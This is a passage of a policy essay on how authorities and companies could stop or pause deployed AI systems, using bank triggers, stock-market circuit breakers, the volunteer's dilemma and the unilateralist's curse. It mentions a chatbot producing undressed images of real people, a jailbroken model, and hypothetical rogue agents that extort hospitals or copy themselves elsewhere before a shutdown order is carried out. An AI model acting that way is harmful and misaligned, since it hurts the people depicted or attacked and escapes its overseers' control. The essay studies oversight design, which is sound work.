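In a sample of 252 failed banks, more than 80% had been on regulators' watch lists, for a median of 631 days before they failed. The law let regulators act on such evidence without waiting for capital to fall, but they often didn't. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action outside the capital process until the last 180 days before failure. In these cases the fixed capital trigger came too late, and regulators who had better information and the power to act on it were often just as late.

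The trigger had some benefits. Regulators told GAO that banks often held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, which is the kind of response Kydland and Prescott would predict. The 90-day deadline also helped state regulators close failing banks despite pressure to give the banks more time. But some officials thought large banks were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. The same could happen with AI, since a government would be most tempted to waive a trigger for the model that the most people relied on.

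The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in March 2023 repeated the pattern. Both had strong capital measures in 2022, GAO found, so the trigger gave no warning. Supervisors had noticed problems at both banks years earlier. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation*, a preliminary review of the failures, they began preparing an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank collapsed seven months later. The two failures may cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion.

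In both 2011 and 2024, GAO proposed adding triggers that give earlier warning, such as risky concentrations of loans or poor management. Of 29 specialists it surveyed for the 2011 report, 23 wanted to modify the system. In *Bank Supervision* (2024), GAO asked Congress to consider requiring such triggers, but Congress had not acted by February 2026, so a bad trigger can evidently stay in law long after its flaws are known.

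### Circuit breakers in the United States and China

A stock-market circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices fall too far in a day. American exchanges adopted theirs in 1988, after a crash in which the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day, and then spent more than 20 years adjusting the threshold. They first set it as a number of points, and by October 1997 the market had risen so much that a fall of only 4.5% halted trading. Regulators' staff judged that fall far too small to justify a halt, and the exchanges raised the lowest threshold to 10%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9%, too little to trigger the breaker, and recovered within minutes.

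Under rules the exchanges revised in 2012, trading halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7%. It halts for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and the market closes for the day at 20%. The 7% threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, including on March 16, one second after the market opened.

The exchanges concluded in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that these halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. On all four days, prices fell further after trading resumed, but never as far as 13%. WFE, a trade group for exchanges, also found that selling pressure eased after the halts.

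China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Prices fell through both levels on Monday, January 4, and again on Thursday, when the market shut less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that night. It said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but that its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive, according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

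China's regulator blamed a "magnet effect", as SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports. Investors who expected a halt hurried to sell before it, which pushed prices towards the threshold. China's design made this worse because only two percentage points separated the short pause from the full closure, so anyone still holding shares after the pause had good reason to sell at once. In the United States, the gap between the first pause and closure for the day is 13 points.

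The thresholds were also too low for such a volatile market. *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, notes that the breaker would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer, which regulators could have calculated before it took effect. The breaker probably wasn't the only cause of the selling, since BOFIT also mentions the approaching end of a six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders. But Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the breaker failed to stabilise the market.

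Economists disagree about whether the American breaker has a magnet effect too. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that predicts one, and reports supporting trading data in which prices became much more volatile as the market approached a threshold. But WFE's researchers found that traders held back just before the halts in March 2020. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, said that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" that month and that the market would probably have been fine without halts.

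The exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody can know what would have happened in March 2020 without the breaker. But the halts were short and trading resumed each time, so even if they were unnecessary, they probably did little harm. That makes some false stops tolerable in the American system. China's breaker did much more harm when it mistakenly closed the market for the rest of the day, twice in one week.

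### The AI cases side by side

Holders relied on judgment in most of the AI cases.

| Case | Trigger | Speed | Evidence | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Judgment, after users' feedback | Four days after release began | Staff observation and user reports | Earlier version restored in about 24 hours |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Judgment, under a published safety standard | 22 days after the crash | Crash video and Cruise's omissions | No set length; permits never restored |
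| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, March 2026 | Judgment, after a refused contract term | One week after the ultimatum | A four-page memo | No end date; one designation still in force |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Judgment, after a jailbreak report | About a day | Amazon's report and unpublished government tests | Lifted after 18 days, on agreed terms |
| OpenAI's hacking tests, July 2026 | Judgment, after monitoring alerts | About three weeks after the June alarm | Unusual activity, then matching stolen credentials | Last copy shut down ten days after the first stops |
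| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Company threshold set in advance | Before release | Tests could not rule out critical hacking ability | Paused work had to meet stricter security rules |

Only Astra's developer had set the trigger in advance, and no customer was using that model. These cases therefore cannot show whether a company would follow its own trigger if that meant withdrawing a product people relied on.

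Case-by-case judgment was sometimes fast and sometimes slow. The decision rule would explain the quick order against Fable 5 if officials cared little about the disruption an outage would cause. It does not explain why OpenAI let its tests continue after the June alarm. OpenAI's staff seem to have underestimated p, and a better sense of the consequences would not have corrected that.

Officials could also borrow the circuit breaker's fixed ending, which the government orders lacked, even if they never agree on a trigger.

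### Designs that combine a trigger with judgment

Fixed triggers and case-by-case judgment can be combined, because a trigger can start a decision without settling it. In the mildest version, when a monitoring tool raises an alarm or a test score crosses a set threshold, a named person has to review the evidence and decide. This prevents failures like OpenAI's in June.

But a compulsory review can become empty paperwork. In August 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the US bank regulators, began requiring its examiners to consider stronger action when a bank left a problem uncorrected. GAO noted that this rule would have required examiners to consider such action against Signature Bank as early as 2019, but not to take any. Officials said they planned to require escalation in such cases. An AI review would need a deadline and written reasons, and preferably a reviewer whose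 bonus does not depend on the product.

A stronger version pauses the system automatically for a short time and leaves any further action to judgment. This prevents harm while people work out what happened. The decision rule supports this approach because C grows with the length of a stop. If C is 1 for a two-day pause and 20 for a two-month suspension, with L still at 50, the pause is justified at a probability of 2% but the suspension needs about 29%. Thin evidence can therefore be enough for a short pause but not for a long suspension. On these numbers, the order against Fable 5 could have been justified on June 12 but not a week later, even if officials had learned nothing new.

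Automatic triggers can pause harmless systems, and if this happens often, a company or government may abandon the trigger, as China's regulator did with its stock market circuit breaker. An attacker or competitor could also set off a pause deliberately. People who expect a pause might even rush to use a dangerous capability before they lose it, which is known as a magnet effect. Pausing only the affected capability would limit the harm from a mistaken pause. Developers should test a proposed trigger against their past records to see how often it would have stopped a harmless system.

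The people responsible for reversing an AI deployment would also need to practise. American exchanges and the firms that distribute their data test the circuit breaker four times a year, and in March 2020 they promptly halted trading in more than 9,000 securities.

The strictest fixed trigger stops the system unless someone votes to continue. For example, a company's board might have to renew a model's approval every six months, or the model would go offline. This keeps a dangerous system from staying online just because nobody will take responsibility for stopping it. It also means that a veto can't block the shutdown, just as a veto couldn't block the return of UN sanctions under the Iran snapback. The 90-day limit for failing banks works similarly, since a regulator who wants to wait has to justify the delay.

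But this default can also shut down a safe system because board members are absent or deadlocked, and it lets a minority demand favours in return for their votes. Suppose an ordinary model has a one in a thousand chance of being dangerous enough to stop. If missed votes are unrelated to whether the model is dangerous, 999 out of 1,000 such shutdowns would be mistakes. If board members knew this, they would probably approve every renewal without reviewing it, much as presidents renew old national emergencies.

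Stopping by default makes more sense after an alarm, when p is already higher, or for a training run, where a delay barely affects customers. A hospital's model should normally keep running until someone finds a reason to stop it, provided that a serious alarm triggers a short pause and the hospital has a backup ready.

Any trigger should set the minimum a holder must do and leave the holder free to act sooner. Without that freedom, a holder facing an unforeseen danger would have to wait until it happened to cross a threshold written for something else. Bank regulators had that freedom and often failed to use it, which is a reason to make holders explain in writing why they are waiting.

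## Why a power held by many may go unused

In January 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X were asking its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed, and Grok was publishing the results. Regulators in many countries faced this problem at the same time. Musk's company xAI could switch off the image feature everywhere. A government could at most stop people in its own country from using Grok, and some could do that much faster than others.

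xAI made the first change. On January 8 it limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, according to BOL News' *Grok AI temporary restricted in Malaysia over explicit content* (2026), which left anyone willing to pay free to carry on. Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday, January 10, and Malaysia did so the next day. They were the first countries to act, as Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*. The Philippines followed on January 16.

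Other authorities only investigated. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, but it would have needed a court order to make internet providers block the service. California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14, and the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms in the EU, opened one on January 26.

On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block the creation of such images wherever they were illegal. Malaysia's regulator met the company on January 21 and lifted its restriction two days later, after X confirmed that the safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The Philippines also restored access that week, and Indonesia did so conditionally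 on February 1.

The blocks probably helped change X's mind, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the investigations, which threatened large fines in richer markets. Countries that held back were not all neglecting their duty. X could remove one feature, whereas a national block took away the whole chatbot, and some regulators may have thought that excessive. Still, countries had an incentive to wait, because a worldwide change to Grok would protect people in every country, while a country that blocked it would lose the service and risk a dispute with its American owner.

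### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this kind of waiting in 1985 as a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that any one of n holders could stop a danger. A holder who acts loses c. If nobody acts, every holder loses b, which is larger than c. A lone holder would always act, but when there are several, each would prefer someone else to act.

Suppose also that the holders decide separately and that each waits with the same probability, q. In equilibrium, no holder can do better by switching, so acting and waiting must be equally costly on average. Acting costs c. Waiting costs b, but only if the other n − 1 holders wait too, so

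c = b × q^(n−1)

Solving for q and multiplying it by itself n times gives the probability that nobody acts:

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If acting would harm a holder a fifth as much as the disaster would, two holders each act 80% of the time, and nobody acts in 4% of cases. With ten holders, each acts only 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to about 17%. Most of the increase comes from the first few added holders. The chance is already 9% with three, and it never exceeds 20% however many there are.

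The cost of acting can matter more than the number of holders. If c falls from a fifth of b to a twentieth, ten holders all fail to act less than 4% of the time, slightly less often than two holders did at the higher cost.

These figures assume that all the holders face the same burden if they act and the same harm if nobody does, know that the danger is real, and decide once without seeing what the others do. The Grok case met none of these conditions fully. Regulators could watch each other, and Malaysia acted a day after Indonesia, although under the model it would be expected to leave the job to the country that had already acted. One country's block could not protect everyone, and acting second may also have been less risky, because a country that joins others is harder to single out for retaliation.

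Experiments suggest that the formula gives good reason to expect individual holders not to act, but predicts poorly how often a whole group will fail to act. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, had 252 students in Zurich play a game in which one player could steal 50 units from each of the others. Any victim could pay 25 units to recover everyone's money. When the number of victims rose from two to five, the share who paid fell from 47% to 24%. But thieves did not keep the money significantly more often, because larger groups had more potential volunteers and each was more likely to volunteer than the theory predicted. Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, notes that experiments typically find this.

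### The unilateralist's curse

Adding holders can also produce too many stops. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can act alone and everyone wants what is best. The members estimate the value of acting separately and make random mistakes. The member with the most favourable estimate determines whether the group acts, and the larger the group, the more likely that member is to be badly wrong. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

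Suppose that ten holders can each shut down a safe AI system, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. The chance that at least one orders a false stop is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

This can happen even if none of the ten is careless or malicious. The same thing happens in reverse when an action needs everyone's consent and any member can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the Security Council's veto as an example. If ten governments all had to agree before an international body could stop a model, the most optimistic of them would decide whether it was stopped.

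The volunteer's dilemma and the unilateralist's curse lead to opposite predictions because their assumptions about the holders differ. In the dilemma, everyone knows about the danger but whoever acts takes a large loss, while in the curse, acting brings the holder no extra loss and the evidence is unclear. Companies with revenue to lose are usually closer to the dilemma, and officials are often closer to the curse.

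National borders partly limit the unilateralist's curse, since a mistaken block in Malaysia leaves Grok running elsewhere. But a company may respond to a limited order by stopping much more widely than the order requires, as Cruise and Anthropic did.

Holders who understand the curse can correct for it. In an auction, a sensible bidder offers less than the item seems to be worth, because winning suggests that everyone else valued it less. In the same way, an official who is about to stop a system alone should ask why nobody else has done so, and demand stronger evidence if many others have seen the same facts. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse depends on how agents reason, and that people are wrong to think it affects any agents who act separately. But this correction can easily become an excuse to wait. If the other nine holders are silent because each expects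 someone else to take on the burden of acting, their silence is no evidence that the system is safe.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should defer to the group, for instance by majority vote. They also raise a serious objection to their own proposal, that lone dissenters have often turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend unilateral action. For AI, a reasonable compromise is to let any employee raise an alarm or tell a regulator, and to require agreement only for a shutdown.

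### How many holders should have to agree?

Suppose each of three holders recognises a real danger 80% of the time and wrongly sees one in a safe system 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the rule for combining their votes makes a large difference.

| Votes needed for a stop | Real dangers stopped | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One holder deciding alone | 80% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 99% | 14% |
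| Two of three | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of three holders to agree catches more real dangers than relying on a single holder, and causes fewer false stops. If each holder has an 80% chance of seeing a real danger, the chance that all three see it is 0.8³, or 51%, and the chance that exactly two see it is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38%, so the two-of-three rule catches about 90% of real dangers. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates false stops but misses almost half of the real dangers.

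Whether two of three is also better than any one of three depends on how likely the danger was before the holders examined the evidence. If a missed stop does 50 times as much harm as a false stop, two of three gives the lower expected harm when the probability of danger is below about 3%. Above that, letting any one of them act is better. A law could therefore require two votes to stop a system that has given no particular cause for concern, but let any one of the three order a short pause after a serious alarm, with a second vote needed to extend it.

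The weakest assumption is that the holders judge independently. If all three rely on the same test report and it is wrong, all three will be wrong, and the vote adds delay without adding accuracy. Suppose they follow a shared source half the time and judge independently the other half, and the source is as reliable as a single holder. They would then catch about 85% of real dangers, and false stops would rise from 0.7% to nearly 3%. In June 2026, at least five companies called US officials after Amazon's warning about Fable 5. If those companies had only heard about the jailbreak secondhand, their calls together gave officials no more evidence than one call would have.

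Political pressure has the same effect. Suppose the House kill-switch bill gave a vote to the two officials whom the Secretary must consult. A president who could dismiss all three, and who wanted a particular company punished or protected, might still control every vote.

Holders should still share their evidence, since one of them may know something that would change the others' minds. They could keep most of their independence by reading the same raw results, each writing down a judgment before hearing anyone else's, and then discussing their judgments. It would also help if they came from separate institutions and at least one had run its own tests.

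A vote can also fail because too few holders can be reached. If each holder is unreachable in one emergency out of ten, and an absent holder counts as a vote to keep the system running, a two-of-three rule catches only 81% of real dangers, hardly more than one holder who is always available.

### An order that nobody has to carry out

A decision to reverse a deployment, even if prompt and correct, has no effect until someone carries it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, examines what would happen if the US government decided to stop an AI system by cutting off its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly and legally. If the companies involved did not cooperate, the government would realistically have to go through the courts.

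Power grid rules do not provide for urgently cutting off electricity to an AI system, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). Lawmakers wrote them mainly to keep power flowing. For example, *The President and the Power Grid*, a Michigan Law Review article, explains that Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order the temporary connection of power plants and transmission lines in an emergency. A utility asked to disconnect a paying customer would have good reason to demand a court order first, and the AI system might copy itself elsewhere before a judge signed one.

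Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last of six steps, each of which depends on different people. The developer or the business using the model has to notice the problem. They or a cloud provider can then disconnect the system from the network, and the developer can shut down the model. If that fails, the data centre's operator can close the facility, though it might refuse until a court ordered it to. After that, officials would have to turn to internet carriers and finally to the electricity company. Cutting the network connections from outside would mean reaching many private companies under laws that are unsuitable, untested or both.

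Carrying out such an order is harder than issuing it, because a single missed connection can defeat it. If ten network companies each had a 95% chance of complying in time, the chance that all ten would comply would be about 60%.

The white paper illustrates the gap with a mid-sized company that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The adapted agent breaks into hospitals and utilities and starts extorting money. The licence limits what the company may build but gives the model's original developer no control over the agent. The House kill-switch bill would probably not help much, because the company would be too small for the bill to cover and the developer could not carry out an order. The British amendment that the government rejected would have worked better, because it placed the duty to comply on data centres.

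Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would implement the decision. The House bill does address how developers would comply, but the criticism holds for everyone else whose help officials might need. The white paper also concedes that officials might quickly set the law aside if civilisation were threatened, but it warns about more moderate emergencies, in which a utility's lawyers would still expect the ordinary rules to apply.

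To close the gap, a law could list who must act at each step, protect them from lawsuits for obeying in good faith, and keep a judge on call to hear disputes within hours. These changes would also make acting less risky for officials, who might then be less inclined to wait.

### Getting someone to act in time

The simplest remedy for waiting is to name one person or agency that must respond first. Przepiorka and Diekmann tested a similar arrangement by giving one victim in each group a lower cost of recovering the money, 25 units instead of 35. The other victims soon left the job to that player, and thieves were caught more often than in groups where all victims had the same cost. They also describe a field experiment in which people heard someone fall from a ladder. Trained nurses were as likely to help when another person was present as other people were when alone.

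In the groups of five, though, the students needed several rounds to settle into this pattern. AI emergencies will be too rare for regulators to learn it by repetition, so a law or an agreement should name a first responder and a deputy in advance. The title alone would not make acting easier and less risky for the responder than for anyone else, so the responder also needs technical staff and legal protection.

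Naming one holder brings back the danger of abuse, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed. The first responder's power should therefore cover only a short pause, and a second body should have to approve anything longer. Other holders should keep their own powers in case the first responder fails. They may then assume that someone else is handling the problem, but that is a smaller risk than having no backup.

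A named responder can still be slow. The European Commission was the obvious authority to deal with X for the whole EU, yet it opened its investigation of Grok three days after Malaysia had lifted its block. A deadline for deciding would help. The responder would have perhaps 72 hours after a serious complaint to restrict the system or formally decline to, and a default rule would apply if it did neither. Officials may respond to a tight deadline by routinely declining, so the deadline works best if they must also explain their decisions.

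Holders who must publish their reasons for not acting have more to lose by waiting. In the volunteer's dilemma, suppose that public blame doubles what each holder who stayed silent loses if the disaster happens. If the burden of acting remains a fifth of the original loss, the chance that none of ten holders acts falls from about 17% to 8%. An explanation of why a jailbreak seems harmless could also teach people how to use it, so an independent reviewer could read the reasons immediately and the public could see them a few months later. Officials should have to justify stops in the same way, because if only inaction led to embarrassment, they would learn to stop anything that worried them.

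Drills would show whether any of this works, and they should include judges and electricity companies as well as AI developers. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may take several kinds of intervention at once, which requires more coordination than blocking one user. A drill can reveal that a phone number is out of date, that two agencies each think the other is in charge, or that a data centre's lawyers will not accept an order by email. It cannot test whether a company would give up a week's revenue or a minister would risk a quarrel with Washington, because everyone knows that the service will be back in an hour.
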